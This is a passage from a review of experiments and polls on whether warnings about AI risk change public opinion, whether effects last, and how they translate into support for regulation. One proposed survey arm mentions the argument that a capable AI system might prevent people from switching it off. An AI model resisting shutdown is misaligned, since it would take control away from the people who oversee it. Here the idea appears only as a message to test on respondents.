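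### Do the effects last, and do they reach policy?

These experiments measured opinions soon after people read or heard something, and none shows whether the change lasted even a week. The effect of a single message may fade quickly, but repeated exposure could build up larger effects, as Hou and colleagues point out. Polls offer a rough check, since about the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast after the warnings of September 2026 as in February. Either the warnings changed few minds on this question, or other news offset their effect.

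We know even less about counter-messages. The objections that Rethink Priorities collected are a good place to start, because sceptics already raise them. Researchers could give people a warning about extinction, then tell some of them that humans can always switch AI off, and ask for their opinions again a month later. Another group could also read the reply that a capable system might prevent people from switching it off. If people's opinions depend on which message they heard last, a campaign's success will depend mostly on how often people hear its message.

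Warnings about AI change some policy views much less than others. After Palm and colleagues' risks article, support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points, almost as much as general beliefs about AI (0.80). Support for regulation rose by only 0.21, about a quarter of the change in beliefs. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, support for regulation rose by about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment fell. One possible reason is that regulation is already popular, so many of the people a warning might persuade already support it. Another is that warnings can make the remedy look useless. If Doomsday readers did lose confidence in safety testing, some may have become more worried about AI without becoming more supportive of laws that require tests.

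*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, should help answer part of this question. It randomly assigned people to different videos and measured their support for AI regulation and redistribution, as well as whether they signed up to learn new skills. It covers AI's economic effects but not catastrophe.

In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI models on various subjects raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. If this is also true of messages about AI, campaigners can't use an opinion survey to find out which message will get the most people to sign a petition.

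The alternatives offered can also affect people's answers more than anything they have just read. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI over mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose a ban over no regulation.
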